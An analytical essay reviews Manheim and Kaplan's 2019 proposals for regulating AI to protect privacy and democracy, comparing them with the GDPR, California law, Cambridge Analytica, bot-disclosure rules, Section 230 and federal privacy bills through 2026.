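# Karl Manheim and Lyric Kaplan's proposals for regulating AI to protect privacy and democracy

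## The law in 2018 and 2019, and the authors' case for rules written for AI

*Artificial Intelligence: Risks to Privacy and Democracy* (2019) is an article in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology* by Karl Manheim, a professor at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles, and Lyric Kaplan, a Loyola graduate who then practiced privacy law at the firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. Most of it describes the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), which companies, governments and political operatives use to profile people and to steer what they buy and how they vote. The authors define AI loosely as computer programs that sense, reason, learn, act and adapt much as people do. The last part of the article proposes about twenty remedies to Congress.

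The article grew out of a lecture at Kansai University in Osaka in April 2018. Manheim and Kaplan dated their first version October 25, 2018, and revised it until April 2019. They wrote it just after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that used Facebook data to target voters, and after Europe's new privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect. Congress had held its first hearing on AI only in late 2016.

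Ten of the proposals concern personal data. They include requiring companies to obtain consent before using a person's data and to build privacy protection into their products, and letting individuals sue companies that break the rules. The other nine describe an AI statute that would require transparency, ban leaving decisions about fundamental rights to machines, narrow large platforms' legal immunity, and break up dominant companies where appropriate. In a footnote the authors call their proposals a "wish list", and they did not expect Congress to act on it soon.

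### A separate law for each industry

The United States regulates privacy through separate laws for separate industries, which lawyers call the sectoral approach, while the European Union has one law for all of them. Manheim and Kaplan list the main federal statutes, which cover health information, financial information, telemarketing, junk email, computer hacking and electronic communications and are enforced by different agencies. Data outside these statutes has only whatever protection it gets from a company's terms of use, a state law or the general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. The health statute covers a hospital's records of a patient's pregnancy, but generally not a retailer's guess, based on shopping data, that the same person is pregnant.

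State laws fill some of the gaps but add complications. Every state requires companies to notify people whose data has leaked, but New Jersey also requires them to tell the state police, and Maryland requires them to tell its attorney general before any of the victims. When California passed a broad privacy act in 2018, technology companies began lobbying for the first time for a federal law that would override state laws. The authors grant that the sectoral approach lets Congress fit rules to a particular business, but they think its drawbacks outweigh that benefit. It helps industries capture their regulators, they argue, and leaves gaps between statutes that allow abuses.

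There was no federal statute on AI. A bill introduced in December 2017 to set up a national plan for AI had not passed. Under President Obama, White House bodies had raised questions of fairness and accountability in reports published in 2014 and 2016. Manheim and Kaplan say the next administration mostly dropped that work and concentrated on promoting AI and removing regulatory barriers.

They also write that Congress had passed no substantial privacy law since the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, which predates the World Wide Web. That claim is too strong, because the health and financial privacy statutes they list date from 1996 and 1999. But Congress had never passed a general privacy law, and that narrower claim is enough for their argument.

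### Why the authors reject self-regulation

Where no statute applied, industry wrote its own rules, with encouragement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency. In Manheim and Kaplan's account, a trade association publishes best practices and works with any company it learns is ignoring them to fix the problem. If that fails, the association can only deny the company membership, so the two authors see no compelling reason for a company to comply. They overstate this a little, since the FTC can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, but a company can avoid that risk by promising little. Voluntary rules tend to fare poorly, as the "Do Not Track" setting in web browsers shows. The setting let users ask sites not to follow them around the internet, but no law required sites to honor the request, and most ignored it.

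Manheim and Kaplan see a deeper problem in how Facebook and Google make money. They argue that both companies are in the data business and offer free services as a way to collect data. Machine learning gives companies reason to gather more data than they currently need, because more data can train better models. As evidence that privacy costs companies money, Manheim and Kaplan cite July 26, 2018, when Facebook's shares fell by about 20 percent, a loss of more than $100 billion that many analysts attributed to the new European rules. One day's trading is weak evidence, and Facebook had also just warned investors of slower growth. Users can't be expected to restrain these companies either. Carnegie Mellon researchers estimated that reading every privacy policy a person typically encounters would take 76 eight-hour days, and anyone who objects to the terms has to go without the service.

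Lessig (1999) had made a better argument for the same conclusion twenty years earlier, in *The Law of the Horse*. He pointed out that the people who gain most from a particular design of the internet will pay to develop it, and will usually get it even when everyone else loses more in total. Privacy was one of his two examples. Groups that defended it had far fewer resources than online commerce, and the FTC had reported in 1998 that it had not yet seen an effective system of self-regulation. Lessig's argument explains why voluntary codes stay weak even if no one in the industry acts in bad faith.

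### The law of the horse

Lessig, then a law professor at Harvard, wrote his essay in reply to Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, and Manheim and Kaplan build their main argument on the exchange. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, Easterbrook (1996) recalled a dean at the University of Chicago who was proud that his law school offered no course on horses. Courts decide many cases about horse sales, races, kicks and veterinary care. Easterbrook argued that a student who read every case about kicks would still not understand the law of torts (civil wrongs). He thought even a future lawyer for the horse trade would do better to study general rules, and that the same was true for cyberspace.

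His second reason was that lawyers' predictions about new technology are very likely to be false. He wrote that his own knowledge of computers would be out of date within five years, so tailoring law to them would be futile. Copyright law had not even settled what to do about the photocopier. He advised developing sound general law on intellectual property and then applying it to computer networks. He did want some changes, including clearer rights and new property rights in internet domain names, so that people could strike their own bargains.

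Lessig answered that law is only one of four things that regulate behavior. The others are social norms, prices, and what he called architecture, the physical world as people find it or build it, such as a wall that keeps out a snoop. Online, the architecture is software, and its designers choose how it works. If a guard in a shop wrote down a customer's name and an assistant timed how long she looked at each shelf, she would notice and could leave. A website can do all of this invisibly, which leaves her no real basis for consent. Whoever wrote the site's software has in effect made the privacy rule. In *Code 2.0*, a revision of a book first published in 1999, Lessig (2006) called statutes "East Coast Code" because Americans write them in Washington, and software "West Coast Code" because they write it in Silicon Valley and Redmond.

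Manheim and Kaplan apply this to AI. An AI system's developers decide what data it takes in and what it is built to achieve, and those decisions bind the people it is used on, though no legislature has voted on them. The software in use in 2019 allowed what Manheim and Kaplan call profound misuse. Until regulators step in, the developers' code governs by default, and the developers profit from the data. Manheim and Kaplan therefore ask for a "law of the AI horse", meaning laws written specifically for AI rather than existing privacy, discrimination or safety law applied to it.

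Lessig did not go so far. He wrote that he was not arguing for any particular regulation, and his conclusion is about what lawyers can learn about regulation in general by studying cyberspace. He did say that society needs a way to act collectively in the relatively few cases where the market leaves an important value unprotected, and he counted privacy among those cases. His argument therefore supports a privacy statute more than it supports a statute for a whole technology.

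### Could existing law do the job?

The authors give the opposing view a single sentence, quoting an article in *The Economist* that suggested adapting existing rules on privacy, discrimination and vehicle safety. That view deserves more discussion. A law against discrimination in lending applies whether the decision comes from a loan officer, a spreadsheet or a neural network, and the agency that enforces it already knows how lending works. *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a later essay from the Knight Institute, reports that the Food and Drug Administration had approved more than 30 AI algorithms for clinical use. The agency did so without a general AI statute. A separate law for AI could also make the same injury lawful or unlawful depending on whether a machine was involved.

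Such a law would also have to specify what it covers, and "AI" has no strict definition, as the Knight Institute essay explains. The term ranges from tools close to the simple regression taught in college to systems that learn by trial and error and generate their own training data. A statute that defines it broadly will cover ordinary statistics, while a narrow definition may miss the next technique. The essay compares AI to electricity and the transistor, general-purpose technologies whose effects depend on the institutions that adopt them. It favors regulation that addresses the tool together with its setting and the policy it carries out, and that takes account of existing public and private law.

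Manheim and Kaplan do have an answer on the adequacy of existing law, although they give it many pages before they raise the debate. They identify several places where established doctrine fails:

- **Intent.** Since *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a government action that produces unequal results violates the Equal Protection Clause only if someone intended the discrimination. Intent usually requires a human being, so a biased algorithm may be beyond the Constitution's reach.
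- **State action.** Most constitutional rights bind government and not private companies, and private companies own most of the technology.
- **Secrecy.** Vendors protect their software as a trade secret. Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, challenged his sentence because he could not examine COMPAS, the commercial program that had rated him likely to reoffend. The state's supreme court rejected the challenge in 2016, partly because the judge had been free to disregard the score.
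- **Opacity.** Even with full access to a deep neural network, nobody may be able to say why it reached a given result, which makes it hard to test the result against any legal standard.

These are real gaps, but only intent and opacity have much to do with AI as such. The state action doctrine also shields a private company that keeps its records on paper, and trade secrecy protects any software. Even the intent problem is limited, because Congress can pass statutes that don't require proof of intent. In employment, a worker could already challenge a practice for its discriminatory effects without proving that the employer meant them. An opponent of AI-specific rules could accept that all these gaps exist and still argue that Congress should fix each doctrine for decisions made by people and machines.

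On the other parts of the dispute, Manheim and Kaplan mostly assert their position. They write that Lessig's view has prevailed in the two decades since, as the internet has affected every facet of law. Easterbrook could have agreed about the internet's reach and still concluded that each field of law should absorb it. According to Cato Unbound's *What Larry Didn't Get*, an essay for the tenth anniversary of Lessig's book, the book had enormous influence on academics, activists and programmers but never really caught on in Washington, where Manheim and Kaplan's proposals would have to pass. Laws that Congress has written for the internet alone, such as the 2003 act on junk email in Manheim and Kaplan's own survey, would have been better evidence.

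Manheim and Kaplan never address the problem of defining AI. Their description of it ranges from "expert systems", whose rules people write by hand, to deep learning. In their conclusion they too compare AI to electricity, saying that it is no more inherently bad and that its effects depend on who uses it and for what. This is nearly the same reason the Knight Institute essay gives for regulating uses. Their list of proposals is also less specific to AI than their argument, since they present six of the ten data proposals as things Congress should do regardless of AI.

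### The two models

Manheim and Kaplan looked first to Europe for what an AI law might contain. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts most EU legislation, to propose rules for robots and AI. The resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, passed by 451 votes to 138 with 20 abstentions, according to Parliament's summary.

The European Parliament wanted to begin with liability, where it made a more concrete case for new law than Manheim and Kaplan do. Under the EU's 1985 product liability directive, an injured person had to prove the damage, a defect in the product, and the link between them. But a robot that learns from experience may hurt someone in a way nobody could have foreseen, even if it left the factory without a defect. The victim may then be unable to identify anyone who has to pay. The Parliament also asked for a register of advanced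 robots in categories where one was needed. It held that people should always be able to get the reasons for any decision made with the help of AI that substantially affects their lives, and that advanced robots should carry a recorder that logs the logic behind their decisions. It asked the Commission to consider creating a European agency for robotics and AI to supply expertise to public authorities.

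Manheim and Kaplan thought such policies could do much to reduce the risks they describe, and that European rules might reach American companies too, as the GDPR had. Their summary makes the model look firmer than it was. They refer to proposed EU laws, but the Commission did not have to propose any; EUbusiness reported that it only had to give its reasons if it refused. They also credit the Parliament with a plan to codify Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the science-fiction rules under which a robot may not harm people, must obey them and must protect itself. The resolution applies those laws to the designers, producers and operators of robots, on the ground that nobody can convert them into machine code. The Parliament's working definition of a smart robot requires at least a minor physical body, so the register would not have covered the advertising systems and news feeds that worry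 Manheim and Kaplan most, although the principle about giving reasons would have covered some decisions made by software alone.

The second model came from AI researchers. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, held a conference at Asilomar in California that produced 23 principles for AI. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) recounts that the organizers had collected views from earlier reports on how to manage the technology and tried to distill them. Manheim and Kaplan draw the values of liberty, privacy, responsibility and human dignity from the principles. They also describe as vitally important the principle that those who control highly advanced AI should use that power to improve, not subvert, the social and civic processes on which a healthy society depends.

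The Asilomar principles are a thin template for legislation. Within weeks, Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, objected that the two principles on transparency were much too narrow because they covered only why an AI system had caused harm and how judicial decisions were explained. Manheim and Kaplan ask for far more transparency than that. The principles are also not binding, which is the fault the authors find with industry codes. California's legislature endorsed them in 2018, but in a resolution without the force of law. The authors claim moral authority for the principles, but enforcement would have to come from Congress.

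The Asilomar principles arose partly from a fear that AI threatens human existence, which Gizmodo listed among the common worries behind the conference. Manheim and Kaplan cite writers who hold that view but twice decline to endorse it. They write in their introduction that humans may not be at risk as a species, but democratic institutions and values surely are, and they rank climate change as a graver danger than AI. They base their case for legislation on the collection of personal data, the profiling of individuals and the manipulation of voters, all of which were already happening when they wrote.

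## The 2019 proposals on personal data and what became of them

Manheim and Kaplan proposed that Congress treat information privacy as a fundamental human right and require privacy by design, meaning that companies build privacy protection into a product from the start and make it the default. Companies would need a person's consent before using their data (opt-in), rather than being free to use it until the person objected (opt-out). They would have to disclose what they later did with the data, and they would be liable for collecting, using or trading it without consent. The law would also recognize that people own and control the data about them. Manheim and Kaplan believed that a statute resembling the GDPR or the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA) could accomplish many of these six goals.

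Manheim and Kaplan made four more proposals because AI was spreading through the data business. First, Congress should set specific requirements for privacy, cybersecurity and anonymity, with statutory penalties and a private right of action, which lets individuals sue without waiting for a government agency. Second, regulators and outside auditors should examine connected devices and the firms that combine and analyze data. Third, Congress should promote blockchain or similar technology as a record of who owns data, so that people could charge for the use of their own. Fourth, humans should supervise algorithms that use personal data, and people should be given reasons for automated decisions.

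The GDPR already covers much of this longer list. It requires security measures, lets people sue for compensation and restricts decisions made without human involvement. The CCPA would not have met the proposal for opt-in consent, because for most adults it relies on opting out.

### What the authors took from Europe and California

Manheim and Kaplan simplify the GDPR to an "opt-in" system, but consent is only one of its six legal grounds for processing data. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, so silence or a pre-ticked box does not count. A company may process data without consent on other grounds, such as when a contract or a legal duty requires it, or when it has a legitimate interest that the person's rights do not outweigh. A European bank, for example, doesn't need a customer's opt-in to record a payment. A US law that required consent for every use would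 be stricter than the GDPR.

Manheim and Kaplan also write, relying on a 2006 news story, that companies in the EU cannot share personal data across borders without the person's express consent. This is wrong. Data moves freely among EU countries. It can leave the EU if the European Commission has found the destination's protection adequate or if the sender uses approved contract terms. Explicit consent is a fallback when neither applies. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an arrangement for transfers to the United States because of American government surveillance. Neither that arrangement nor its 2023 replacement required individuals' consent.

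Their reading of Article 22 also needs correcting. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions where a contract requires such a decision, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly agrees. Manheim and Kaplan suggest that this may keep AI out of sentencing, bail and parole altogether. But a judge who reads a risk score and then decides, as in Eric Loomis's case, has not left the decision solely to a machine. The GDPR also does not apply when the authorities process data to prosecute crimes or carry out sentences. A separate 2016 EU directive covers that processing, and its rule on automated decisions is also limited to those based solely on automated processing.

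Manheim and Kaplan's argument about the duty to record why a company processes personal data is stronger. They expected the duty to cause problems for firms that mine data with no particular purpose, because those firms' records would go out of date whenever they found a new correlation. They also valued the GDPR's fines, which can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. France fined Google about $57 million under the GDPR in January 2019.

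Manheim and Kaplan took a broad definition of personal information from California, which includes browsing history and the inferences a company draws about a person. The CCPA gave residents the right to see their data, have it deleted, opt out of its sale and not be treated worse for using these rights. Manheim and Kaplan mention that it allowed "limited" private lawsuits. The limit is severe, since residents can sue over certain data breaches but not over a company's refusal to delete their data.

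### Cambridge Analytica as a test

Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, offered a personality quiz as a Facebook app, and about 270,000 people installed it. Facebook then let apps collect data on installers' friends too, so Kogan obtained data on up to 87 million people. (Manheim and Kaplan describe all 87 million as Americans, but Facebook's figure was worldwide, with about 71 million in the United States.) Cambridge Analytica combined the quiz scores with other data, up to 5,000 data points per person by Manheim and Kaplan's account, and used the resulting profiles to target political advertisements. Taking the data was a serious failure, but it is doubtful that the profiles changed many votes. On that point, Manheim and Kaplan rely on a boast by the firm's chief executive.

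Consent from the quiz-takers would have solved very little, because more than 99 percent of the people affected never installed the app. An opt-in rule protects them only if everyone the data describes must consent for themselves. The proposal to make companies liable for collecting data without consent seems to assume such a rule. Under that rule, Kogan's data collection and Facebook's decision to allow it would both have been unlawful.

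Privacy by design would have been the most reliable protection. If Facebook had been required to share only the data that a quiz needed, its software would have blocked the request for friends' data without users having to read or click anything. Facebook closed off this access in 2014 and 2015, too late to recover what Kogan had collected. Outside audits might then have caught the problem. When Facebook learned in 2015 that Kogan had passed the data on, it accepted written assurances from him and the firm that they had deleted it. A duty to disclose later uses would have helped less, since Kogan was already breaking Facebook's terms and had no reason to announce it. Human supervision would have made no difference, because people were running the campaign.

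This case also makes the penalties proposal look stronger. Britain already had a general data protection law, but its regulator could fine Facebook no more than £500,000. A fine of four percent of Facebook's 2017 revenue would have been about $1.6 billion. In the United States, the FTC obtained $5 billion in July 2019, but only because Facebook had violated a settlement it signed in 2012. A company without such a settlement would have faced no comparable fine for a first offense.

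### The limits of consent

The estimate of 76 days for reading privacy policies also counts against Manheim and Kaplan's own request for opt-in consent, since a person who has no time to read a policy cannot read it before clicking "agree." One advantage of an opt-in rule is that a person who ignores the request keeps her privacy, but that advantage disappears when the company will not provide the service until she clicks.

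Caitriona Fitzgerald, deputy director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, told a House subcommittee that each soccer league her eight-year-old joins requires her to download a new app to see the schedule, and that the app has no "disagree" button (*Testimony of Caitriona Fitzgerald*, 2026). At the same hearing, Representative Cliff Bentz, an Oregon Republican, said he often scrolls quickly through policies and automatically clicks "yes", according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Fitzgerald also warned that a proposed rule requiring parents' verified consent for any use of a teenager's data would show parents so many pop-ups that they would soon ignore them.

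AI systems can infer facts that people neither expect nor want to reveal, as Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy* (2025). Better consent forms cannot fix this problem. Most privacy law applies its protections when data is collected, and inference bypasses them. A shopper may have agreed only to let a store keep her purchase history, but the store can use it to guess that she is pregnant. Solove regards much consent to data collection as a fiction. He wants the law to rely less on individuals managing their own privacy and more on analysis of harm and risk.

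Solove agrees with Manheim and Kaplan that existing privacy law falls far short, but he rejects their premise that AI needs its own body of law. He argues that AI mostly remixes and worsens old privacy problems, so a properly designed privacy law would go a long way toward solving them. He acknowledges that another law professor, Eric Goldman, disagrees and thinks privacy experts make avoidable errors when they set policy outside their field. Solove's argument is more convincing, at least on the ten data proposals, because hardly any of them would work differently if a company used ordinary statistics instead of AI.

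### Ownership, blockchain and anonymity

The proposal to record data ownership on a blockchain has aged worst. A blockchain is a ledger shared among many computers that is hard to alter. Being hard to alter makes it useful for proving who owns something, but conflicts with the right to have data deleted under the GDPR and the CCPA. A designer can avoid the conflict by storing the data elsewhere and putting only a coded reference on the ledger, but the ledger then cannot stop anyone who has the data from copying it and using the copy without recording that use.

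Ownership is a doubtful remedy for lost privacy. Owners can sell, and people who need money will sell first. That is hard to reconcile with Manheim and Kaplan's request that Congress treat privacy as a fundamental right, because the law does not usually let people sell such rights outright. The payments would also be small. By their figures, Facebook's revenue was about $54 a year per user in North America, so a user who sold everything could hardly expect more. Some data also has several natural owners. A list of friends describes everyone on it, but if the quiz-takers had owned their lists, they could have sold them to Kogan.

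The request for anonymity procedures conflicts with Manheim and Kaplan's own evidence. They report that researchers re-identified Australian patients from supposedly anonymous billing records, and that another study matched 95 percent of people from fitness-tracker data. They conclude that anonymity in public is "an illusion at best". The GDPR handles this problem better than they acknowledge. It counts data as personal if someone could identify the individual by means reasonably likely to be used, so removing names from a file is not enough to escape the law.

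Kaplan restated the case in *Deseret Magazine* in early 2025, in an essay adapted from the article and published opposite one by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. She asked for a federal privacy law similar to California's, explanations of algorithmic decisions that significantly affect people, and regular audits of high-risk AI systems. She added international agreements and public education. She did not mention blockchain, data ownership or private lawsuits. A magazine essay has less room than a law review article, so the omission does not prove that she had changed her mind. But she praised California's right to opt out of data sales and did not repeat the demand for opt-in consent.

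### California and Europe since 2019

California has since adopted several measures close to the 2019 proposals. Its voters amended the CCPA in November 2020, adding rights to correct data and to limit the use of sensitive data. They also created the California Privacy Protection Agency, the first American agency devoted to privacy. A later statute lets residents make a single request for every registered data broker to delete their data.

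The agency's rules on automated decisions took effect in January 2026, and businesses have until January 1, 2027, to comply. They cover decisions on lending, housing, education, employment and health care in which a machine replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. A business must tell people beforehand that it uses such a system, explain its logic on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Having an employee approve every result exempts a business only if the employee understands the output, reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Other rules require risk assessments and cybersecurity audits. Manheim and Kaplan wanted third parties to do the auditing, but the rules let a business use its own auditor if that person is independent enough.

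Europe's courts have meanwhile strengthened the parts of the GDPR that Manheim and Kaplan admired. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a German credit agency's score was itself an automated decision when lenders relied on it heavily, so a company cannot always avoid Article 22 by leaving the last step to someone else. In 2025 the court held that a person refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check was entitled to a clear explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complex formula was not enough. Such an explanation is close to the justification they asked for.

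In 2023 the court also ruled on a German order that Manheim and Kaplan had cited when it was new. The order barred Facebook from combining data from different sources without users' voluntary consent. The judges held that people can validly consent to a dominant company's terms, but that the company must prove the choice was free. Users must be able to refuse particular uses of their data without losing the whole service, if necessary by paying a reasonable fee for an equivalent version.

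The European Commission has since moved to loosen the GDPR. In May 2025 it proposed exempting more mid-sized companies from the record-keeping duty. In November it proposed wider amendments that would narrow the definition of personal data, confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop AI, and make it easier to use automated decisions in contracts. The change on legitimate interest would move the law further from the opt-in model that Manheim and Kaplan saw in it.

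### Federal bills and the dispute over state law

Congress came closest to a general privacy law in 2022, when a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) by 53 votes to 2. Kerry (2026), in *Springtime in Washington means it’s time for another round*, recounts that Speaker Nancy Pelosi declined to bring the bill to a floor vote because Californian leaders objected to its partial override of state laws (preemption). A successor, the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA), failed in 2024. It lost support among Democrats and civil rights groups because its Republican sponsor removed a ban on discriminatory uses of data. Senator Ted Cruz also opposed letting individuals sue.

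House Republicans then wrote a bill without Democrats, the SECURE Data Act, which Representative John Joyce of Pennsylvania introduced on April 22, 2026 (Zweifel-Keegan and Botero, *SECURE Data Act*, 2026). The table compares the three bills with the 2019 proposals. It draws mainly on *Comparing Recent Federal Data Privacy Bills* (2026) by ITIF, a technology policy think tank that favors the newest bill.

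| | 2019 proposals | ADPPA (2022) | APRA (2024) | SECURE Data Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in consent | Personal data generally | Sensitive data and minors' data | Sensitive data and minors' data | Sensitive data and teenagers' data |
| Limit on collection | Through privacy by design | What a product or service needs | What a product or service needs | What the company's disclosed purposes need |
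| Checks on algorithms | Audits, human supervision, reasons | Impact assessments and design evaluations | None in the latest draft | No assessments; opt-out from some profiling |
| Lawsuits by individuals | Yes | Limited | Limited | No |
| Override of state law | No position | Partial | Partial | Full |

The two earlier bills limited collection more strictly than the SECURE Data Act does. Under them, a flashlight app could not collect a user's location, because a flashlight does not need it. Under the SECURE Data Act, the app's maker could list advertising among its purposes and then collect the data needed for advertising. Fitzgerald told the subcommittee that Connecticut's attorney general has called the same formula in his state's law an "exploitable standard". Maryland has adopted the stricter rule and bans the sale of sensitive data even with consent. Limits of this kind put the idea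 behind privacy by design into practice without relying on anyone to read a policy, and they are a better model than the opt-in consent that Manheim and Kaplan emphasized.

Supporters of the 2026 bill point out that 22 states now have general privacy laws, which differ and leave people in other states unprotected. ITIF argues that a single national standard would lower costs, that strict limits on collection are expensive, and that private lawsuits would lead to baseless claims. It also notes that almost no state privacy law lets individuals sue. Fitzgerald replied that many of those state laws follow a model first drafted by technology companies. Older federal privacy statutes, including those covering credit reports and video rentals, do allow private suits, and most set a minimum that states may exceed. Fitzgerald called the bill worse than no federal law because its rules are weak and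 it overrides state law very broadly.

Illinois's 2008 statute on biometric data, which Manheim and Kaplan cite only in connection with data breaches, shows what private suits can achieve. It requires written consent and lets people sue, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle a class action under it. Enforcement under the SECURE Data Act would be much weaker. The FTC and state attorneys general would have to give a company time to correct a violation before taking action. Fitzgerald puts that period at 45 days and ITIF puts it at 180.

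Manheim and Kaplan reported that the industry was lobbying for preemption but did not say whether their own federal law should override state laws. The bills have since failed over that question. Kerry thinks no bill can pass unless Congress overrides most state privacy laws in return for strong protections and some right to sue. The SECURE Data Act would override state laws without providing either. According to Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee, it would also end Californians' ability to have their data deleted through a single request. It could therefore leave Californians with less of what Manheim and Kaplan wanted than they have now.

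Two rival bills from March 2026 show that the parties remain far apart. The Online Privacy Act (Office of Rep. Lofgren, 2026) is the closest to the 2019 proposals. It would create a federal privacy agency, require information security and let individuals sue. Its sponsor, Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, called privacy "a fundamental right", as quoted in Biometric Update's *House bill sets up new clash over federal privacy rules* (2026). Senator Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, introduced the other bill, which would override many state laws and allow no private suits, according to congress.wiki's *Consumer Data Privacy and Security Act of 2026* (2026).

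None of these had become law by the fall of 2026. Captain Compliance's *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026) counts 49 privacy proposals in the current Congress through September. Two had passed, one on intimate images published without consent and one on the data of people applying for mortgages. Almost 40 percent of the proposals concerned children or education. On September 1, a House subcommittee advanced one of these after replacing a ban on social media for children with a requirement that parents consent to the use of their children's data, according to Roll Call's *Panel punts kids’ social media ban for data consent mandate* (2026). Congress is thus still legislating for one group or industry at a time and relying on consent.

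## The 2019 proposals on elections, platforms and AI systems and what became of them

Manheim and Kaplan devote almost twenty pages to elections and the news media, but their article contains no list of election-law reforms. Their argument is about disclosure, because election law relies heavily on voters being able to find out who paid for a message. Nobody reports the money spent on a covert social media campaign, and often nobody can trace it, so foreign and illegal interference goes undetected. They accept that the First Amendment apparently protects false campaign statements. They think having to use their real names imposes some discipline on speakers, which covert campaigns escape.

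They also write that no legislation had come of the bills introduced in response to election hacking, which is not quite right. Congress imposed sanctions on Russia in 2017, partly over its interference, and gave the states $380 million for election security in 2018, but it did not change the disclosure rules. The Honest Ads Act, a 2017 Senate bill that never passed, would have made large platforms keep a public file of political advertisements and their buyers. The bill covered only paid advertising. Russia's Internet Research Agency bought about $100,000 worth of Facebook ads, while ordinary posts by its fake accounts may have reached 126 million people.

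Under stricter European Union disclosure rules that took effect in October 2025, political ads must carry a label showing who paid, how much, and whether the advertiser targeted particular groups. Google and Meta stopped running political ads in the EU rather than comply. Honest campaigns thus lost a way to reach voters, and the rules do not cover unpaid accounts run in secret.

The second half of the 2019 proposals is a nine-part outline for an AI statute. Two of its items relate to elections. One would require machines to identify themselves, and the other would narrow the legal immunity of large platforms.

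### Bots that must identify themselves

Manheim and Kaplan propose the first of these items, "full disclosure by autonomous actors", as an addition to Asimov's three laws of robotics. They take it from the privacy advocate Marc Rotenberg's suggestion that robots should have to identify and explain themselves.

California passed a much narrower rule in September 2018. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) makes it unlawful to use a bot to communicate with someone in California with the intent to mislead that person about its artificial identity. The user must also intend to deceive the person about the content of the message in order to promote a sale or influence a vote. An account counts as a bot only if "all or substantially all" of its activity is not the work of a person, so an operator might avoid the law by having an employee write some of the posts. The act sets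 no penalty of its own and imposes no duty on the service providers of online platforms.

The 2019 proposal has none of these limits. It would have covered any bots behind the comments that flooded the Federal Communications Commission in 2017, when the agency was considering repealing its net neutrality rules. California's law would not have, because those comments concerned neither a sale nor an election. But neither rule would have stopped most of the Russian campaign, because a duty on machines does not cover people who lie about who they are. Manheim and Kaplan call the campaign a "highly adaptive AI operation", but the American indictment describes hundreds of employees, some of whom worked day and night shifts under invented American identities.

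A 2025 bill, California AB 410, would extend the disclosure duty to people who use bots to communicate autonomously, but section 17941 of the state code still had its 2018 wording in May 2026. Newer laws do not require intent. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to disclose that they are artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. The EU's AI Act has, since August 2026, required developers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Of the nine items, this one has come closest to becoming law.

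### Platform immunity

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects platforms from copyright damages if they remove infringing material when notified of it. Manheim and Kaplan would limit both protections for large platforms that fail to take "technologically feasible steps" against disinformation campaigns.

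The copyright law shows that Congress can attach conditions to immunity, but it is difficult to decide what a platform should lose for breaking them. Suppose a network of fake accounts spreads a story that a candidate has dropped out, and the platform does too little to stop it. If the platform loses immunity only for that story, it faces little risk of being sued, because hardly any law lets a voter sue over a political lie. If it loses immunity for everything its users post, it faces lawsuits over pirated films and unrelated insults, and will probably delete anything risky. Manheim and Kaplan do not say which penalty they mean.

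"Technologically feasible" is also a poor standard. Holding every post for human review is feasible, for example, but few users would accept the delay. Manheim and Kaplan also quote the verdict that AI "isn't up to the job" of catching fake news. A workable statute would specify the steps platforms must take, such as verifying who buys political ads. Any such rule would also have to survive a First Amendment challenge.

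The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 uses a different method. Very large platforms must assess the risks they pose to elections and take reasonable measures against them, or face fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. They keep their immunity for users' posts. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the act, partly because its public archive of advertisements was inadequate. This method is better than the 2019 proposal because it penalizes platforms directly for failing to meet their obligations.

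Congress has not adopted the 2019 condition. A 2021 Senate bill would have imposed a similar one for a single subject, by removing immunity for health misinformation that a platform's algorithms promoted during a public health emergency, but it died without a vote. In December 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham proposed repealing Section 230 altogether after two years. Courts have disagreed about what Section 230 covers. One federal appeals court held in 2024 that it did not protect TikTok's own recommendations, while another held in 2025 that it did protect Facebook's.

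### Access to code and data

Three of the nine items concern access. Manheim and Kaplan want transparency about how AI systems work, including access to their training data. They also want disinterested outsiders to be able to reproduce the results, and openness in AI development generally.

Trade secrecy is the main legal obstacle, and it has grown since the Supreme Court made software harder to patent in 2014. Manheim and Kaplan concede that their plan may require open source code and would undermine trade secret law unless Congress changed that law too. They suggest exempting disclosures that regulators require, making patents easier to get, and giving companies property-like rights in data. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets are property, so the Constitution may also require the government to pay if it publishes secrets that a company submitted under a promise of confidentiality.

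Showing the code and data only to regulators and auditors who must keep them confidential would avoid most of this. It would also avoid a conflict with the other ten proposals, which are meant to protect the personal information that training data often contains. Since January 2026, California has taken the more modest step of requiring developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data.

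General openness is harder to defend. Manheim and Kaplan cite a 2017 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in support of it, but Bostrom warned that openness could intensify competition and leave the leading developer less able to slow down for safety. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot take them back. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) finds that the Court's rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating models with published weights.

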